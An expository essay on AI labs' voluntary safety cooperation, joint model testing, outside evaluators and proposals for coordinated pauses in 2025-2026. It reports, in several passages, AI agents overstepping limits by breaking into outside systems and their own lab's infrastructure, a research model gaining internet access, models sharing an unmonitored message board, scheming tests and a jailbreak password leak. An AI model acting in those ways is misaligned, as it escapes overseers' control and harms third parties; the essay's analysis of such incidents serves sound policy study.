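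The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September ones 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, fits the gap better than the date of signing does. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, especially as Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024. The Forum may have helped its members comply, or large companies with many safety staff may have been more likely both to join and to score well.

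### Whether compliance followed self-interest

Companies most often met the parts of the pledges that were useful to them or that asked for little.

| Part of the pledges | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
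| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |

Every company described its model's capabilities, which also serves as advertising, but fewer than a third reported safety evaluations. The companies averaged 53% on information sharing overall, although all 16 earned one of the four points just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They averaged 37.5% on the other three. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models.

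The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated images and audio, is partly a result of the scoring method, because half of the companies made no image or audio models and mostly received the points automatically. The companies that did make them still averaged 84%, and most of those had helped run the industry's own standard for labelling content.

Self-interest explains the results on weight security less well. Stolen weights would let a rival run a model that was expensive to train, so companies have strong reason to protect them, yet this commitment had the lowest average score. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which is counted as 0% in the abstract's figure and 100% in the detailed table. Both figures measure what companies disclosed, not what they did, and a company may guard its weights well without publishing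 its methods. The same problem affects information sharing, since two companies can exchange findings without disclosing that they did.

Companies scored an average of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. These low scores are harder to excuse, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Some companies may have decided that the reports were not worth the work of handling them, as curl's maintainers later did.

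The study also could not show what the companies would have done without the pledges. Its scores are consistent with companies doing what suited them and receiving credit for it afterwards. The main outside pressure was reputation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford says this pressure works only if governments and the public are paying attention. Wildeford adds that a widespread voluntary practice can become the standard by which courts judge whether a company was negligent. That would give even a company that never signed a reason to follow the practice once enough of its competitors had signed.

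### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
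- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting autonomously in dangerous ways

A company that receives such information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or designing tests. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged more limited exchanges. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

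In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not say how many items each member contributed or which flaws anyone fixed as a result, so outsiders can rely only on its own claim that the agreement works.

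The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as reciprocal and therefore heavily dependent on trust. It warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear penalties from regulators, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. In principle, members could stop sending findings to a company that contributed nothing, without hurting anyone else, much as mail operators could refuse mail from a single server.

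Other members would have to notice that a company was withholding findings before they could respond. Anyone could test whether a mail server relayed spam, but nobody outside an AI company can tell what its researchers have found and not disclosed. A member could share minor jailbreaks for years while withholding its important discoveries. When detection takes that long, cooperation in the repeated game is very hard to sustain unless the gain from cheating is small.

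A company usually gains little by keeping a jailbreak secret, because it can protect its own model and has little to gain if a rival's model helps somebody build a weapon. Reporting a dangerous new capability gives away more, because rivals learn how far the company has got and perhaps what to try themselves. The Forum says members have shared the information its agreement covers, but the examples it gave in February 2026 were all vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and protocols.

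Members also share readily when the information protects their products. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which the companies' terms of service restrict. A copy may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety reason to stop distillation, but the companies would want to stop it anyway.

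### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own models (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested four models that then powered ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

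| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's messages conflict with them | Slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Worse than o3 and o4-mini overall |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up |
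| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving the people in charge | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

One test put a password in a model's hidden instructions and had users try to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores on the easier version. On another prompt, Opus 4 correctly identified the attack in its reasoning and concluded that it should return nothing, but then quoted the password while explaining this to the user.

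According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment when it tested OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily than o3 with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs.

The results are poor evidence about which company's models were safer. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, because each company knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. People had written the prompts for the test of conflicting instructions by probing OpenAI's models for weaknesses. Claude may have looked strong partly because nobody had probed it in the same way.

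Each company got a set of tests designed by people with different assumptions, which it could not easily have produced alone. OpenAI cited Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior" as a useful check outside the areas it normally studied. But most of what Anthropic found matched problems OpenAI was already working on, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. The exercise therefore caused OpenAI little embarrassment and probably taught it only a moderate amount.

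No second round appears to have been published. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new agreement. The published exchange shows that two direct competitors can publish criticism of each other's products without an outside body to organize it. A single exchange cannot show that reciprocity works, because neither company had to decide whether to continue after a disappointing result.

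### What nuclear operators had in common

A serious accident at one AI company could hurt all of them, through the harm itself or the public anger and restrictions that followed. Companies can also learn from one another's mistakes. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked other companies during tests. Anthropic attributed this to human error. The break-ins had gone unnoticed at first. OpenAI's announcement may have led Anthropic to look for such cases, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

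American nuclear operators were in a similar position after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They believed another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared exposure. INPO inspected each plant with teams that included staff from other operators, and it circulated lessons from accidents and near misses. It kept its inspection reports confidential, but it gathered the chief executives in one room and told them how their plants compared.

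Embarrassment in front of peers did not always make operators improve. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. The industry's own insurance company added to the pressure by covering only INPO members. INPO could keep its dealings with operators friendly and confidential partly because other bodies could impose severe penalties.

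The Frontier Model Forum cites nuclear energy and aviation as industries to learn from, but it lacks comparable backing. Its agreement is voluntary, it does not inspect its members, and it has not said that a company would lose insurance or permission to operate by leaving. Its published list of participants in May 2026 did not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any Chinese developer. An accident at one of those companies could damage the members' reputations as much as an accident at a member would. The Forum plans to pilot information sharing with other frontier developers.

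Nuclear operators also had much less to lose by sharing. Most were electric utilities with regional monopolies, so an operator that explained a safer way to run a pump did not lose customers to the plant that copied it. An AI company might lose customers to a rival that used its findings. Suppose that sharing a finding would lower the chance of an accident at a rival by one percentage point, and that the company would lose 100 if the accident happened. Sharing is then worth 1 to the company, before counting anything it gets in return. The company will share a jailbreak that gives it no advantage, but it will keep a training method secret if secrecy is worth 5. Sharing may be worth less than 1, because the company would lose less from the accident if some of the rival's customers switched to its products.

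### Antitrust law and terms of service

Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead argues that most safety collaborations would probably survive a legal challenge, but that legal uncertainty can deter companies from attempting them. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. In December 2024, US agencies withdrew their guidelines on which collaborations were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreements to pause development pose a harder legal problem because they limit what companies produce.

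Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. That is possible, but each company also had a commercial reason to keep an unreleased model away from its rival. The restriction matters for safety either way, because testing a released model can't prevent its release and doesn't cover any more capable models that the company is using internally.

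The companies disagree about how much antitrust law restricts their cooperation on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law permits. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). By then, the Forum had been sharing information for more than a year under procedures designed to comply with antitrust law. Antitrust law is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to sharing jailbreaks, though it may matter more for unreleased models and research plans.

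Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would resemble a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. In mid-September, however, Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as slim.

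An exemption would remove a legal risk but wouldn't give companies a reason to share. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan their own standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. INPO's history suggests that such a body will struggle to make a stubborn member comply unless somebody else can punish that member.

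The companies' terms of service also complicate testing. Testing a rival's model thoroughly means collecting many of its answers, which is also the first step in distilling it, or training another model on those answers. On August 1, 2025, weeks before the joint results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. The two companies still completed their exchange, but the dispute shows that access for safety tests depends on each company accepting the other's account of how it uses the answers.

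### Outside evaluators and the limits of disclosure

An outside evaluator can examine information that a company would never give a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with such evaluators, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. The evaluator needs access, which the company can refuse, and the company needs a credible assessment, which it can't get from an evaluator who approves everything. In 2026 METR worked with OpenAI on an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and with Anthropic on one of Claude Opus 5.5, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

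METR has criticized a company that gives it access. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reviewing evidence Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

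Anthropic still gave METR access afterward. METR's November assessment used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

Anthropic redacted the most informative evidence in that assessment, which is reasonable if it kept rivals from copying methods that would speed up a dangerous race. The redactions also protected Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered. Evidence about how AI speeds up research is useful both for judging the danger and for building better models, so a company has a strong commercial reason to hide some of the facts that matter most for safety. METR's involvement partly solves the problem, because METR saw the evidence and gave the public a conclusion, but other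 developers still can't check that conclusion or learn from the details.

Evaluators also depend on what a company's employees are allowed to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluator METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

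The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff send to outsiders, including evaluators, and an employee can break them with good intentions. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may now tell evaluators less, and METR could not easily tell what it had missed.

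## Proposals for AI labs to slow down together

Outside evaluators can report how fast an AI lab is moving but can't slow it down. In 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down, and each company held back some of its own work. The labs would sacrifice much more in a joint slowdown than they do by sharing jailbreaks, because each would give up development time in a competition it might lose.

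### From the first pause to the White House Accord

Before the summer, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. The company said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but nobody had a way to verify such a pause (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

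OpenAI's first pause was unrelated to that offer. On July 20, after finding that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model that has already learned from text practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. On August 26 OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, according to The Rundown AI. Much of the computing power went to other work in the meantime, according to OpenAI data described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

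On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected labs to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, Fortune (2026) reported.

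Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast (Amodei, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarizes his two reasons: AI had started to improve AI across the industry, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause had been premature. He wrote that studying alignment on the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

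Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

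On September 29, during that pause, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The Accord's commitments are voluntary, and it encouraged the kind of embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed. In early December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline limits how fast a company may train its models, but the auditors could be useful to a later agreement that does. The six companies include SpaceX, whose AI company was missing from the Frontier Model Forum's list of participants.

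### The proposals of November

On November 22 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of a measure called perplexity and proposed that developers use it to set "common limits". They would commit not to cross a limit until people reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people, loosening the limits as safety methods improve, and requiring labs to prove their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they didn't say where the first limit should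 be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the essay as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the limits can't constrain anyone until they have numbers.

Amodei published his second essay the same day, outlining a federal law and announcing a delay. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was holding back the release of its latest model, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. The essay supports ABC News' account. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a wait of six weeks or more. Pretraining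 is the first and largest stage of learning from text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

The confusion probably comes from two other delays described in the same essay. Anthropic had recently postponed some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

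Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

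L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats this as a measure of general intelligence because a good text predictor is also a good text compressor, and Pachocki thinks new abilities emerge mainly from better compression. He expects "further transformative capabilities" as models enter the range from 0.70 down to 0.68.

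That range is narrow at the current pace. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using figures for 13 models, that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI would have needed eleven months to cross the range at the old rate but needs about seven weeks at the new one. A rule based on perplexity would therefore leave little time to argue over whether somebody had broken it.

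Labs can't directly compare their published losses. OpenAI measured its loss on a small sample of text from its own codebase, which other labs do not have. Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token and the one that divides it into 125 has a loss of 0.56. A limit based on loss per token would stop the second model first because its loss is spread over more tokens.

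OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, and it is, because the labs could divide the total by the number of characters instead. They would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on, and someone trusted to run the test.

### Kaplan's reply

The harder problem is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this as his main objection on December 4. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomed the proposal but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit.

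His examples appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own chart supports him, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

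Kaplan also thinks labs could cheat with almost no downside by changing the training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays as capable. A lab that hit the limit would shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. When OpenAI restricted reinforcement learning in the summer, it moved the computing power elsewhere, and a cap on pretraining would presumably move computing power to reinforcement learning.

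He would keep loss as one measure and also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close some loopholes but give the labs more to disagree about, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research already use different definitions.

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected to any limit on what a finished model can do, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and a lab could jump ahead as soon as the limit lifted. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power used for AI research, but prefers to block new models that lack adequate safeguards, because that rewards a lab for developing the safeguards sooner.

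### What a lab risks by waiting

If a lab secretly breaks a joint pause, a rival that keeps to it loses roughly the time it takes to discover the breach. The rival can restart after losing two weeks if it finds out that soon, but it may lose six months if it finds out only when the other lab releases a new model. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

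A limit on capability has a different drawback for the leader, which has to stop first while the other labs can keep going until they reach the limit too. If every lab stopped on the same day, each would keep its position. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, a rival with a loss 0.02 higher would catch up in about seven weeks without breaking the agreement. The labs that are behind therefore have more reason to favor such a limit than the leader does.

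Detection is the weak point of nearly every version.

| Measure | Does it depend on what other labs do? | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional offer to pause | Yes | Nobody reliably, without a system for verifying it |
| OpenAI's two pauses | No | OpenAI's staff |
| Pachocki's common limits | Yes | Someone with access to each lab's unfinished models |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No | Anthropic's staff and its embedded evaluators |
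| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Anthropic's staff and its embedded evaluators |

Even a lab's own staff may miss problems during training. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, models that OpenAI was training had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in.

An advantage of Pachocki's proposal is that labs track loss throughout pretraining, so an evaluator working inside the company could see it approach the limit during the run. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access to its models. A joint rule would need evaluators inside every participating lab, with permission to tell the other labs when one of them had passed the limit.

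Labs may dispute the condition for resuming more than the limit itself. A lab that believes it has built an adequate successor to today's monitors could resume in good faith while its rivals accuse it of cheating. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

### A prize that ends the game

Cooperation in the repeated game depends on later rounds, and a lab that builds superintelligence first might not need them. In the basic game (R = 3, P = 1, T = 5) with a discount factor of 0.9, lasting compliance is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Defecting is worth 5 now and 9 over all later rounds, for a total of 14, so the players have a strong incentive to comply.

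Now suppose that defecting also brings a probability w of winning the race outright, which ends the game and pays a prize worth V today. Defecting is then worth

5 + wV + (1 − w) × 9.

If a defector's chance of winning, w, is 0.2, a patient player does better by defecting once the prize, V, is worth more than 89, which is about three times the value of lasting cooperation (30). The other players cannot deter this by threatening to punish the defector later, because they cannot punish a player who has won.

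Fear of the technology reduces a lab's temptation to defect. Suppose the prize is worth 100, so the lab would defect, but it also sees a 30% chance that a system it built in haste would escape its control and leave it with nothing. The prize is then worth 70 on average and defecting is worth 26.2, so the lab complies. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future. If they mean it, a victory won without adequate safeguards is worth little to OpenAI, and a limit has a fair chance of holding. Fear does much less to restrain a rival that considers itself careful enough to win safely.

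Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) modelled such a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two teams compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely. An unsafe team advances s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, teams tend to copy strategies that have earned others more.

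When the prize is much larger than everyday costs and profits, the main results follow from four payoffs, scaled so that the prize per unit of time for a team working at the safe speed is 1. Two safe teams get 1/2 each. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the safe team gets nothing and the unsafe team gets (1 − p)s. Two unsafe teams get (1 − p)s/2 each.

If cutting corners makes a team s times as fast but causes a disaster with probability p, two teams do better both being safe than both cutting corners when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. A team that is equally likely to meet a safe rival or one that cuts corners compares the payoffs from being safe, 1/2 + 0, with those from cutting corners, (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, and it prefers safety only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, both teams are better off if both are safe once the risk of disaster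 passes 33%, but safe behaviour takes over only once the risk passes 78%. Between those two levels, teams cut corners even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

Punishing every unsafe team helps in that middle range of risk. At lower risks, it suppresses risk-taking that leaves the teams better off in the model. Han and colleagues therefore tested a version in which teams chose whether to pledge safety, and only those that broke a pledge were punished. This gave good results across the short races they studied, whether peers or an institution imposed the punishment.

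The model counts only the teams' own gains and losses, and the disaster strikes the team that cut corners. But an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, so restraint would be worthwhile at much lower risks than 33%. The favourable result also depends on someone who can detect and penalize broken pledges. None of the autumn 2026 proposals named anyone to do either, so the model is better evidence for adding sanctions than for expecting the proposals to work as they stand.

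### Antitrust law and joint pauses

An agreement among competitors to pause resembles the deals that antitrust law exists to prevent. Agreements to limit output are among the few that American courts usually treat as automatically illegal. Felstead applies this concern to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers are told to stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the first developer has dealt with the danger and met set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves to the scheme.

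- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, even under public pressure, there is little risk, because the law applies to agreements.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it without considering its benefits.
- If each lab signs separately with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products, so a court might see an agreement among all of them.

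The terms that make a pause credible, such as a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence in an antitrust case that the labs have an agreement. The labs might not be able to defend that agreement on safety grounds. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and held that such a defense was contrary to the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the agreement.

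Pachocki's common limits could be legal or illegal under antitrust law, depending on how labs adopt them. Kaplan describes labs adopting them individually, which carries the least legal risk but is also the weakest commitment. An industry standard with auditors and penalties would carry more risk. The antitrust exemption that senators have sought would cover sharing safety information but not an agreement to stop training. Even if federal officials chose not to sue, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could, and a company that loses a private case may owe three times the damages.

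A law requiring every lab to stop at a given threshold would largely solve the problem, because labs that stopped to obey it would not be conspiring. Amodei's outline includes a speed limit on self-improving AI, and he suggested that Congress could let a federal standards center decide when a pause is warranted. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was close.

### Developers outside the agreement

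An agreement among American labs to slow down would last only as long as their lead over everyone else allowed. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A series of joint delays would use up the lead. Each lab would expect the others to resume as the lead ran out, so it would have less reason to hold back earlier.

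Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead, that the United States probably needs a deal with China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. Amodei seems to expect that a domestic slowdown could be enough, without explaining why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This dispute depends less on the size of the lead than on how long alignment research will take, and nobody has good evidence on that.

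Security affects how long the lead lasts. If a Chinese developer can steal an American model or copy its abilities by distillation, a lab that pauses loses its advantage. Stein-Perlman expects that a theft of American research would probably end any slowdown immediately. Anthropic's decision to use part of its delay to protect model weights therefore has a second benefit, because a lab that trusts its own security can wait longer.

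The White House announced in September that it would set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each country learn about the other's accidents, but it would not show whether either had stopped training.

### Whether one lab should go first

Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. Pausing first makes sense in the repeated game when each side doubts the other's intentions, because a lab that only wanted to win could easily call for restraint but would be unlikely to pause for six weeks. Tit for Tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments, also starts by cooperating.

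The labs did reciprocate in disclosing information. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, although they gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, and cited Amodei's call for shared safety measures. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Each lab could see exactly what the other had disclosed, and publishing the figures was a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

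The record on pauses is weaker. No lab stopped training after the 2023 open letter. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed its own security failures, and Amodei tied the end of Anthropic's delay to its safety progress, without mentioning what OpenAI or Google might do. Whether a rival matched the delay or exploited it would therefore not affect how long it lasted. These pauses may have changed how the labs see one another, but they were not offers to cooperate.

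Anthropic had argued before the summer that a lone pause would mostly change which lab was in front. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with numbers. A lab that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does, would expect stopping alone to lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The weakness of this argument is that every lab can make it about itself. If two labs each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, but both keep racing.

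It is also unclear how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors weren't very worried, though other news may have moved the shares. Another reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training that it had planned anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, and a rival that suspects this is true has no reason to delay in return. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if they were free to report how the company used its computing power during those weeks.

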